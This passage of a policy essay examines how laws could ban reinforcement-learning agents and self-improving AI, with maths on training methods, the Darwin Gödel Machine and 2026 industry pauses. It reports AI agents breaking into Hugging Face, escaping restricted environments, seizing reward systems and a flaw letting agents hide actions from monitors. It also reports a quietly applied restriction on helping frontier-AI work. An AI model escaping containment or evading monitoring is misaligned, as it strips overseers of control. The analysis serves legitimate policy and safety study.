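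The ban would apply only to planners that are "sufficiently capable". Cohen would start with a list of abilities that would let an agent take over infrastructure, then estimate the resources and type of training needed to produce them. He suggested training compute as a crude measure, with a limit that might lie at 10 to the power of twenty-something or thirty-something FLOP. Anything below it would be exempt. He would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, since in his view even a perfect imitator is no more competent than the person it imitates. The ban would therefore depend on both the kind of algorithm and the size of the training run.

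Osogami notes that the *Science* article does not say how much compute is enough, and he also objects to the measure itself. Much of an agent's ability to reason now comes from computation during use, so an agent could stay below a training limit and become a strong planner afterwards. He doubts that limiting computation during use would help much either, because several people can run the same agent in parallel, one run can reuse stored results from another, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

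He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human, however its makers built it. If experience shows that sequences of up to, say, 99 actions carry very low risk, the agent may go on to 100. This closes the gap that search opens, but it assumes that actions can be counted in law, when one action might send a single email and another might start a program that sends ten thousand.

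The word "long" in the definition needs a measure too. RL researchers usually express the horizon through a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes each later reward count for less than the one before. With a factor of 0.99, an endless series of equal rewards is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 times a single reward, so the agent's horizon is about 100 steps. With 0.999 it is about 1,000 steps. An inspector could read the discount factor in the training code. But 100 steps last one second if each step is a motor command lasting a hundredth of a second, and 100 days if each step is a day's work on a contract. A limit would have to be set in hours or days, and the code may not show how long a step takes.

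Cohen concedes that the ban would certainly catch harmless systems, but argues that research into the boundary would reduce their number and that it is too dangerous for governments to wait for a precise one. Some researchers hope that weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. He doubts this would work for RL agents, because an agent that took control of the reward system could also give its supervisors the maximum reward for doing nothing.

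He says that colleagues who disagree with him usually call the matter speculative or name a risk that worries them more, rather than finding fault with either step of his argument. His argument is that advanced RL agents will be very good at maximising reward, and that maximising reward fully requires removing threats to it. The first step deserves more scrutiny than he reports it getting, because "good at maximising reward" can mean that the agent scores highly on the tasks it trained for, or that it pursues reward by any route it can find. The conclusion follows only from the second meaning.

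### The formula for reinforcement learning

A legislature could still decide to name RL, since most of today's agents go through it. It would then have to define the term, either in words, as training by trial and reward, or in mathematics, as the search for the weights θ that give the highest expected reward J. If π(a) is the probability that the model picks action a, and R(a) is the reward for that action, then

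> J(θ) = Σ π(a)·R(a)

with the sum running over all possible actions. For an agent, a stands for a whole series of actions and R(a) for the total reward.

To improve the weights, a developer needs the gradient ∇J, which shows how J changes when each weight changes slightly. The rewards do not depend on the weights, so only π changes. A rule of calculus, ∇π(a) = π(a)·∇log π(a), turns the gradient into an average over the model's own choices:

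> ∇J = Σ π(a)·R(a)·∇log π(a)

The developer can therefore estimate it by letting the model act n times, multiplying each reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the action that earned it, and taking the mean:

> ∇J ≈ (1/n)·[R(a₁)·∇log π(a₁) + … + R(aₙ)·∇log π(aₙ)]

Engineers call this the policy-gradient estimator, and many RL methods for language models refine it. It raises the probability of each action the model took, in proportion to the reward that followed.

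Evolution strategies do something that looks different. The developer makes many copies of the model, adds small random changes to the weights of each, scores the copies, and moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. If s is the size of the changes and εᵢ is the random change in copy i, the estimate is

> ∇J ≈ (1/n)·[R(θ + sε₁)·ε₁/s + … + R(θ + sεₙ)·εₙ/s]

This is the policy-gradient formula with weights in place of actions. The developer draws a whole set of weights at random from a bell curve centred on θ. For a bell curve of width s, the gradient of the log-probability of drawing θ + sε is ε/s. Substituting this for ∇log π(a) in the earlier estimator gives exactly the evolution-strategies estimator.

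Policy gradients and evolution strategies give the same result for a model with a single weight, θ, and two possible actions, one rewarded with 1 and the other with 0. The probability of the rewarded action is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ = 0. Under policy gradients, the model picks the rewarded action half the time, and each such pick contributes 1 × 0.5, because the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5. The other picks contribute nothing, so the average is 0.25. Under evolution strategies, the developer tries θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1. The first copy earns 0.525 on average and the second 0.475, so the estimated gradient is (0.525 − 0.475) ÷ (2 × 0.1), which is also 0.25.

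For years this equivalence had little practical importance for large models. A model with a billion weights can change in so many directions that a random one is almost useless, and most researchers assumed that evolution strategies would need impractically many copies of the model. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first successful use of the method to fine-tune all the weights of language models at the billion-parameter scale, without first reducing the number of weights to search. The paper presents the method as a "fundamentally different" alternative to RL that needs no backpropagation, the step that computes gradients through the network. This was a first demonstration by people who favour the method, on models far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights. It does not prove that evolution strategies could train a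 leading agent, but it makes it unreasonable to draft a ban on the assumption that they could not.

Whether the ban covers evolution strategies depends on how it defines reinforcement learning. A definition in which a system tries actions, receives a reward and changes to get more reward covers them fully. A technical definition that mentions the gradient of the model's log-probabilities does not, even though policy-gradient methods and evolution strategies both estimate gradients using the same mathematical identity.

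### Imitating the best attempt

The boundary is even less clear when the training step itself is ordinary imitation. Suppose the two-action model picks the rewarded action with probability 0.5. A developer draws two attempts, keeps the better one, and trains the model to imitate what she kept. If the imitation is perfect, the new probability is the chance that at least one of the two attempts was the rewarded action. The old chance of failure gets squared in every round:

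| Round | Chance that both attempts fail | New probability of the rewarded action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.0625 × 0.0625 = 0.0039 | 0.996 |

A developer can have a model attempt a task, keep some of the attempts, and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Three rounds of this can raise the success rate from about 50% to nearly 100%. A prosecutor could argue that this is RL, since the model tries actions, something scores them, and the model changes to score higher. The defence could answer that the only training step is supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward number. Both have a point. Imitating an attempt moves the weights along ∇log π(a), so the first update is the policy-gradient estimator with a reward of 1 for each attempt the developer kept and 0 for each one she discarded.

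The loop also complicates Cohen's exemption for imitators, since the model in the table imitates only the better half of its own outputs. The exemption would have to cover only imitation of unselected human behaviour, because choosing examples by their results reintroduces the goal.

Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train chatbots, removes the trial as well. The developer starts with pairs of answers, A and B, and people's judgments of which is better. Training adjusts the model to reduce

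> −log S( log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

for each pair in which people preferred A. Here π₀ is the model before this training, and S is the function S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). No reward appears, and the model does not have to produce anything while it trains. Yet the formula comes from an RL problem, in which a developer learns a reward from the same judgments and maximises it with a penalty for drifting away from π₀. If people prefer A nine times out of ten and the model starts at 0.5, both methods lead to a model that answers A with probability 0.9 (with the penalty at its standard weight). Real training runs stop short of the ideal solution and the two can then differ, but a legislature would struggle to explain why one route to 0.9 is a crime.

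In return-conditioned learning, the developer collects records of past behaviour, each with its final score, and trains a model that takes the score as input and predicts the actions. If half the records in the two-action case show the rewarded action with a score of 1 and half show the other action with a score of 0, the model learns which action goes with which score. A user who then asks for a score of 1 gets the rewarded action almost every time. Researchers often classify this method as "offline reinforcement learning", although the training step is again plain imitation.

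### Distillation

Unlike the methods described so far, distillation need not use a score. One laboratory trains a teacher by RL until it picks the rewarded action 99.6% of the time, and another trains a student to copy the teacher's answers. The student also reaches about 99.6%, but an inspector who reads the second laboratory's code finds no attempts, scores or rewards. The teacher may be in a country without a ban or predate the law.

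According to Cohen, an imitator is about as competent as whatever it imitates, which is reassuring when it imitates a person but much less so when it imitates an agent that learned to pursue a goal. He also thinks it plausible that a system that imitates human text has abilities it doesn't show, and that further training towards another objective could bring them out.

| Method | Who makes the attempts? | What the update uses | Reinforcement learning? |
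|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients | The model | Rewards | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Altered copies of the model | Rewards | By the verbal definition |
| Imitating the better of two | The model | The attempts that scored higher | Disputable |
| Direct preference optimisation | Often an earlier model | People's choices between two answers | Usually not |
| Return-conditioned learning | Anyone whose behaviour is on record | Recorded actions with their scores | By some researchers' usage |
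| Distillation | The teacher | The teacher's answers | No |

Drafters could extend the ban to any model that learns from the outputs of an RL-trained system. But chatbots trained with RL have written a good deal of the text now on the internet, so a developer who trained a model on recent web pages could break the law without knowing it. A limit on the share of such text in the training data would help only if someone could tell it from human writing.

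They could also widen the definition of RL to "any training that adjusts a system to raise a score for its outputs". That wording covers the first four rows of the table, if "score" is read generously, but it also covers almost all machine learning. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs outputs a label, and training raises its score for correct labels. Mathematically, this differs from RL with a reward of 1 for the correct answer only in that the classifier's developer already knows which answer is correct.

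### Chatbots, robots and the word "agent"

The sample clause also requires that the training make the transformer "act as an agent", so whether it spares harmless products depends on the meaning of "agent". Osogami uses a standard textbook definition, under which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, and he counts uttering a word as an action. On that definition, the polite customer-service chatbot described at the start is an agent. The clause would also cover nearly every commercial chatbot, since developers have generally trained them with RL on human feedback.

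Cohen said that today's chatbots are technically RL systems, "just not very strong ones", because most of their ability comes from imitating human text. A ban on RL would still cover them because of the small final adjustment that RL makes. His own definition suits ordinary chatbots better, since a model rewarded only for whether a person liked one answer has no long-term goal to plan for.

But a company could use the same code with a different reward, such as 1 if the customer renews her subscription next month. Training would then favour whatever conversation keeps her paying, and the system would begin to look like one that plans weeks ahead. The architecture and algorithm would be the same, and only the line of code that specifies the reward would differ. An inspector who checked only for RL would treat the two products alike.

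The sample clause has the opposite fault when it forbids the warehouse robot, which plans only a few boxes ahead and took little compute to train. The *Science* proposal would exempt the robot on both grounds. Limiting the clause to systems with a long planning horizon and a minimum amount of training compute would therefore exempt many harmless systems. It would not affect the equivalents in the table above, because none of them depends on a short horizon or low compute.

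### The pauses of 2026

Two leading companies recently set themselves limits that mention RL by name. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer but went ahead with smaller training runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

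The wording contains three conditions: a method (RL), a generation of models (the latest) and a purpose (deployment). Axios shortened this to "deployment-focused" RL in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks after its announcement, OpenAI itself described the pause differently, as covering "certain frontier training". The August wording excludes RL on a research model that the company never meant to release, although such a model could attack other systems from inside the laboratory just as easily. This hardly matters in a voluntary pause, because the people who wrote the wording know what they were worried about. But in a statute, "intended for deployment" would let a developer avoid the ban by calling a training run experimental.

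OpenAI's other measures from the same weeks depended less on the training method and more on what a model could do and what it could reach. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI had stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and it let each workload resume only after checking it. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations with tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, even when no training was taking place.

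After the break-ins by its own models, Anthropic instead paused "higher-risk RL environments" for unreleased models for several weeks and built an automatic monitor for them. Other RL could continue. By 31 August most of the paused training had resumed, but some environments were still closed pending human review and others pending a better monitor. The phrase "higher-risk RL environments" places the risk in the practice task, which fits the experiment with the 80 flawed environments.

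A regulator would have to inspect the environments in which agents are trained. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and, during that time, flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks and openings for reward hacking. Some human reviewers had earlier dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. An outside inspector could confirm from a company's code that it was using RL, but Anthropic's own staff had trouble finding the environments that made the training risky.

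| Pause | What the company stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on the latest models intended for deployment | After two weeks, with smaller runs under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, largest run | One large RL run | Restarted on 28 August, under new security requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | After several weeks for most, later for the rest |
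| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | After 11 days, on 1 October |

The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape to the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed RL training and internal use of the models. A pause on RL alone would have been too narrow, because the agents that found the escape routes were not being trained at the time.

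In every case the company decided when its own conditions had been met. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended this kind of pause in August. She argued that pacing means giving laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than imposing a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The proposal in *Science* would also end when a condition is met, but that condition is a theory of how to build safe planning agents, which is far more demanding than repairing an enclosure. Outsiders could check little of what the companies did. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production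 safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

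## Banning self-modification and recursive self-improvement

The last part of the sample clause makes it a crime to "build an AI system that improves itself". A developer could not escape this wording by replacing the transformer with Mamba, or policy gradients with evolution strategies, because it does not mention a particular architecture or training method. However, its scope is unclear. "Improves" could mean any change that raises a test score, and "itself" could refer to a program, a set of weights or a company's whole series of models.

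### Four kinds of self-improvement

Researchers and politicians use the phrase for at least four activities.

*Self-editing* happens when a running system rewrites its own code. A language-model agent usually rewrites the scaffolding around the model, such as its prompts, its tools and the rules for using them, and leaves the weights unchanged.

*Continual learning* means that a model's weights keep changing while people use it. Some spam filters work this way, adjusting whenever a user marks a message as junk. Companies usually release a chatbot with fixed weights and later replace it with a new version.

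*Automated AI research* is the use of AI systems to do the work that produces the next model, such as writing training code, running experiments or generating data. One model helps to build another without having to change itself, and people may still choose the goals and approve the results.

A *closed loop* is automated AI research in which people no longer make the decisions. Each model designs, trains and tests its successor. Most people who fear recursive self-improvement have this in mind, because each model could be better than the last at building its successor, and the pace would no longer depend on how fast people can work.

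Some cases still fall between these activities, such as the notes that many agents keep. An agent that writes "run the tests before editing anything" in a file it reads at the start of every task has changed its later behavior without changing its code or weights. A ban on self-modification that covered notes would forbid every assistant with a memory, but one that exempted them would let a system accumulate instructions that no person wrote.

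### What the proposals would forbid

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing agreed on a list of things that AI should never do. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes the rule that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and assist. The rule also applies to creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so it covers automated AI research as well as self-editing.

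The words "be able to" make the rule stricter, because a system would cross the line by having the ability, even if it never used it. This makes the ban partly result-defined, so the statement puts the burden on developers to show, by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the line. The statement has no legal force. The scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an article from the research group FAR.AI.

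In its plan *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI objects more broadly to AIs improving AIs. Taken on its own, that phrase would cover automated AI research even if a person approved every step.

Khanna's planned bill is narrower. Besides recursive self-improvement, it would ban models that change their own "core objectives, containment or shutdown controls" without human involvement, Stan reports. Containment and shutdown controls are usually separate pieces of software, so an inspector could check whether a model had altered them. Changes to objectives are harder to check, because no line of code specifies a language model's goals, which depend on its weights, its instructions and the rewards it received in training. In the simulated tests described earlier, Anthropic's deliberately mistrained model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, but it is unclear whether that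 would count as changing a "core objective".

On television the day before CNBC's report, Khanna described recursive self-improving AI as "AI that can train itself". He said that nobody could build it yet and that governments should act before anyone could, IANS reported in *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. He seems to mean a closed loop. The headline of Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) shortens the term to "recursive AI", omitting the most important word, "self-improving". In programming, a recursive procedure is any procedure that calls itself, and most of these have nothing to do with AI.

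Khanna also said that the Sanders–Casar bill would target recursive self-improving AI, but the sponsors' one-page summary does not mention self-improvement. Casar comes closer in a press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, where he says the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". As The Standard describes it, the House bill's temporary pause would prevent anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system above its compute threshold, which would also stop continual learning in those systems.

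A third American proposal has "self-improving" in its title but bans nothing. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the legislation tracker PolicyRisk lists as H.R. 10180. It covers the agreements under which federal evaluators test leading models before release. Evaluators could sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much of the research behind the new model AI had carried out. The developer might also have to estimate how much of that AI work took place "without human review" and explain the estimate. Evaluators would have to test whether the model could do AI research by itself. The bill would place no obligations on companies that signed no agreement.

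| Proposal | Activity it describes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Improving or copying itself, or creating comparable systems, without human approval and assistance | Red line without legal force |
| Khanna's planned bill | Recursive self-improvement; changing its own objectives, containment or shutdown controls | Ban until safeguards exist and an agency approves |
| Sanders–Casar, in Casar's words | Developing new AI instead of humans | Immediate halt |
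| Whitesides–Harrigan | Doing AI research, with or without human review | Disclosure on request, and tests |

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a good real system for testing definitions like these because its makers describe each step. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help. Nobody can produce such a proof for most changes to an AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

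They began with a single coding agent, which consisted of a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then went through 80 rounds of the same procedure:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
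3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents proved useful. The ancestry of the best agent includes two that scored below their parents but led to better descendants.

On SWE-bench, a set of tasks that require changes to existing software, the agents' success rate rose from 20% to 50%. On the full version of Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools, and began making several attempts at each task and using another model to pick the best. A run took about two weeks, and the resulting agent still performed worse than the best proprietary agents of the time.

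Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes to later agents. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the better agents in the full system were also better at improving agents, which is the feedback that "recursive" refers to. The evidence comes from coding tests, and editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so the result does not show that the same feedback would appear in research that requires other skills.

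A prosecutor would probably win a case against this system under the sample clause. The defence could argue that no agent changed itself, because each one wrote a modified copy and left the original unaltered in the archive. The Beijing statement rules out that argument by also covering the creation of new systems. The definition Khanna gave on television does not cover the system, because the underlying model's weights never changed and so nothing trained itself.

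That omission matters because the gains did not depend on the model that made them. When Zhang and colleagues ran the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the best agent's code, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% in the original code. A system can therefore become more capable without any training run, and a ban that applies only to training would not cover that improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was still some way from a closed loop. People chose the tests, started the run and monitored the changes. They also wrote the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive, which the agents could not alter. A ban drafted in 2025 might have covered only systems that rewrite their own improvement procedure, which would have exempted the machine. Other researchers have since built such a system. In Hyperagents, described in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for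 making modifications can itself be modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task, so an inspector has no separate generations to compare.

### Ordinary techniques that fit the words

Developers have improved AI systems automatically for years, and few people have called it dangerous. Before a large training run, for example, they must choose settings such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. They often have a program train perhaps 100 small models with different settings, then use the best combination for the large run. Engineers call this hyperparameter search, and it doesn't require a person to look at the 99 rejected combinations.

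Drafters could exempt the technique by saying that the search program is not AI. But some search programs learn from earlier trials which settings to try next, and a court might well call that AI. Zhang and colleagues also mention a 2021 optimiser (the component that decides how to adjust a model's weights) that took part in its own training. A ban on AI that trains itself would cover that optimiser if a judge read the ban literally.

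Programs that play chess and Go are an even clearer case. In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself, without human games or teachers. Researchers used this method to reach superhuman strength in both games in 2017. "AI that can train itself" fairly describes such a program, although Khanna says the technology he wants to ban does not exist yet. He presumably means general systems, but then his definition needs a condition about capability, as the ban on reinforcement learning did.

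Language models can also learn from their own output. Suppose a developer has a model answer a yes-or-no question five times, takes the majority answer, and trains the model to give that answer. If the model is right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. Training on the majority answers and repeating the procedure raises this to 81%, and a third round raises it to 95%, without anyone supplying a correct answer. On a question the model gets right only 40% of the time, the same three rounds reduce its accuracy to 5%. The procedure makes the model more consistent, which improves accuracy only on questions it already gets right more than half the time.

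Training material written by a model is called synthetic data. A developer may use it to train the same model further or to train a successor, and a person usually decides to start the training. If using synthetic data counts as self-improvement, the ban would cover a common step in post-training. If it doesn't, a system could produce all the training data for its successor without anyone breaking the law, as long as a person started the run.

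In the last common case, a coding agent writes part of the software that will train the next model, and an engineer reads it, corrects two lines and approves it. The agent does not modify itself, and few people would call this recursive self-improvement. It is still automated AI research, and only the engineer's contribution separates it from a closed loop.

### How much of the research AI already does

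Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its shared software in May 2026. It also says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that people supervised all of that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

The first figure is about three times the second, although the work was done at the same company three months earlier. Writing code is only one part of research, and an engineer may have specified in detail what Claude should write. If a law forbade AI to do more than half of the work on its successor, Anthropic would be in breach by one of its own measures and well within the limit by the other. A developer whose licence depended on the number would also have a reason to prefer the lower one.

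In November 2026, Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its stock-market listing. In the part transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), co-founder Tom Brown says that moving Claude to a new make of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. He says that when the company began using AMD chips in 2026, its Mythos model did the work in three days "with basically no human intervention". The claim comes from a sales presentation, and the video does not show what the engineers did during those days. The task is also hard to classify as self-improvement, since running Claude on more chips does not make it more intelligent.

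Brown thinks it matters anyway, because he measures a company's strength by its effective compute, meaning its hardware multiplied by its efficiency gains. If one discovery lets developers train an equally good model with a quarter of the compute, their effective compute quadruples, and a second discovery that halves the requirement again raises it to eight times the original. He tells investors that he expects Claude to find such savings "entirely by itself" in future, so that they come faster and faster, and he presents this recursive self-improvement as an advantage.

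The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart that Willison reproduces. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers use agents much more, but not how much of the research the agents do.

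The pace of research does not rise in proportion to AI's share of the work. If a project consists of 100 days of work, done one task after another, and AI does 26 of those days' work instantly, people still need 74 days, so the project goes only about 1.35 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share f of the work instantly, the project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f).

| AI's share of the work | Greatest possible speed-up |
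|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Real projects don't follow this pattern exactly, because some tasks run in parallel and a faster tool lets people attempt work they would otherwise have skipped. Experiments also need time on chips, which limits the speed-up even when AI does everything else. But the pattern explains why going from 90% to 99% of the work automated could matter far more than going from 10% to 50%. A limit set at half the work would forbid a great deal of ordinary assistance for a small gain in safety, while a limit close to 100% would depend on accurately measuring the last few percent, which consists largely of human decisions.

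### What counts as a human decision

Most of the proposals rely on a person to separate acceptable research from forbidden research, but they differ on that person's role. The Beijing statement requires "approval and assistance", the monitoring bill mentions "review", and Casar objects to AI that works "instead of" humans.

Suppose an agent proposes a change to the training software, and an engineer sees that the automatic tests passed and clicks a button to approve it ten seconds later. She has explicitly approved the change but has not reviewed it in any ordinary sense. Whether she assisted depends on whether writing the original instruction counts as assistance, and whether the agent worked in her place depends on what she would have done otherwise. Companies could easily have a person click the button every time.

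The number of changes makes the problem worse even if everyone is conscientious. If a company's 200 engineers approve 2,000 changes a day and each spends two hours reviewing, they have 12 minutes for each change. If agents then produce 10,000 changes a day, the engineers have less than two and a half minutes for each. The company would still satisfy a rule that a person must approve every change, and its records would look the same except for the larger numbers. More time would not necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments.

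A regulator could define a "human decision" by how reliably the reviewer notices faults, which can be measured. Inspectors might add changes with known faults to the review queue and count how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted faults when they see ten changes a day but only 40 when they see fifty, review at the faster pace is not much of a safeguard. However, inspectors can plant only faults they understand, and people who fear self-improving AI worry most about changes whose effects no reviewer would recognise.

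The law could instead require human approval only for fewer, larger decisions, such as whether to start a major training run or whether a new model may work on its successor. A person can spend weeks on a decision like that, and a refusal would stop the run or keep the model off that work. Amodei's possible wait of 60 to 90 days would come at this point. But much of the evidence would come from tests that AI systems wrote and ran, so a person who wanted to refuse might have little independent information. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its benchmark score without a training run, so a system can improve that much between two such decisions.

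Either version would conflict with commercial incentives. Brown told investors about the three-day project because it needed so few people. A rule that made people spend more time on each decision would remove some of that saving, which supporters of a ban see as part of its purpose.

### Why this ban may still be the most useful

The sample clause names transformers and reinforcement learning because leading systems use them, but it names self-improvement because people fear the process itself. If a laboratory's AI agents designed a successor with an unfamiliar architecture and training method, the bans on transformers and reinforcement learning might not cover it, but a ban on AI that builds its own successor still would.

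Such a ban could also help other rules last longer, because keeping people in charge of AI research would limit how fast it could go. A rival design that the geospatial rule didn't cover appeared after nine months, and a company with thousands of capable research agents might find several alternatives before a legislature could hold a hearing.

The narrowest version, a ban on a closed loop, would not stop any existing work if Khanna is right that nobody can currently build one. A ban on reinforcement learning, by contrast, would cover nearly every commercial chatbot. The closed-loop ban might also attract unexpected support. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to the Office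 of Rep. George Whitesides in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Khanna argues that China's government has even more reason to fear losing control, because it runs a more closed society.

The burden would not stay low, however. Companies would approach the closed loop gradually, removing one human decision at a time, and no single removal would look like the start of something forbidden. A law that applied only when the last decision disappeared would come too late for people who think the danger begins earlier. This is a reason to pass something like the monitoring bill first, since regulators need several years of figures, along with the underlying logs, to see how quickly the human share is falling. The archive that Zhang and colleagues kept shows that developers can record which agent made each change, at least in a small experiment.

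### What it would also stop

A wider ban, on automated AI research, would affect much more than recursive self-improvement. Engineers at AI companies use the same coding agents as other engineers, and they use them for billing systems and websites as well as training software. A rule against AI improving AI would make it an offence to let an agent do even routine work on training software, such as fixing a program that crashes when a disk is full.

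Anthropic tried a narrower restriction in June 2026, when it made its Fable 5 model less helpful with requests aimed at developing leading language models. Its examples were pre-training software, systems that spread training over many chips, and AI chip design. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of its traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If that estimate was right, the most sensitive work is a small part of what people do with AI, and a carefully written law could leave the rest unrestricted.

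Anthropic soon withdrew the policy, Willison reports, after researchers protested its decision not to tell users when the restriction applied. The restriction also covered only customers, so Anthropic's own staff could go on using its best models to build better ones. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes slowing self-improvement, replied that a company that wanted a slowdown should stop using its top-ranked model for its own research and let everyone else use it. He claimed that the frontier could not then advance, by definition, but a competitor could use the model to build a better one and take the lead. He was right, though, that restricting outsiders does not prevent a self-improvement loop inside the company.

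Safety research is harder to exempt because much of it uses AI to examine and change AI. The Beijing statement itself recommends automating the evaluation of models, with human oversight. OpenAI used teams of agents to find holes in its restricted environments before it resumed training in October. Zhang and colleagues made a first attempt at using the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods. They also suggest that self-improving systems could have one part that the rest cannot modify and that can stop everything else, but testing this would require building a self-improving system.

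An exemption for safety research would have to distinguish it from capabilities research, but the same change often makes a model both safer and more capable. A model that makes fewer false statements is safer to consult about a medicine and more useful as a research assistant, so a company applying for the exemption could truthfully describe the work either way.

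## Encryption export controls defined by key length

Words such as "agent" and "improves itself" are hard to apply because nobody can measure them exactly. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of encryption software by the length of the secret key, which any programmer can count. Even so, the limit lasted less than a decade, for reasons that only partly apply to AI.

Encryption uses a procedure called a cipher to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values. Each additional bit doubles the work for an eavesdropper who tries every key. A 56-bit key therefore has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

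American intelligence agencies read foreign communications, and strong encryption makes that harder. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the export controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government watch and influence commercial products, which vendors had to submit for review before exporting. Americans could still make, sell and use encryption of any strength within the United States.

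### From 40 bits to any length

The State Department kept encryption on the Munitions List, its register of military goods, and until 1983 it required an individual licence for every export. In 1992, after an agreement with a trade group for software publishers, it let some mass-market programs move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. The main conditions were that the program

1. encrypted data with RC2 or RC4, two commercial ciphers, using a 40-bit key;
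2. never applied both ciphers to the same data;
3. did not let the user or another program change the cipher or the key length;
4. used a cipher with a key of at most 512 or 64 bits, depending on its type, to exchange the secret key.

The allowance specified two ciphers as well as a 40-bit key length, although officials generally approved other 40-bit ciphers too, one product at a time. The committee could find no "specific analytical basis" for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

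The condition about applying both ciphers shows that officials worried about combinations, since encrypting a message twice can protect it better than encrypting it once. The committee recommended a similar safeguard for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the government had adopted in 1977. Exporters would be free to sell DES products as long as users could not apply the cipher three times. Applying it three times, known as triple DES, resists the best known attacks about as well as a 112-bit key would. A limit on a single model's training compute has the same weakness if a developer can get the dangerous ability by combining several models that each stay below the limit.

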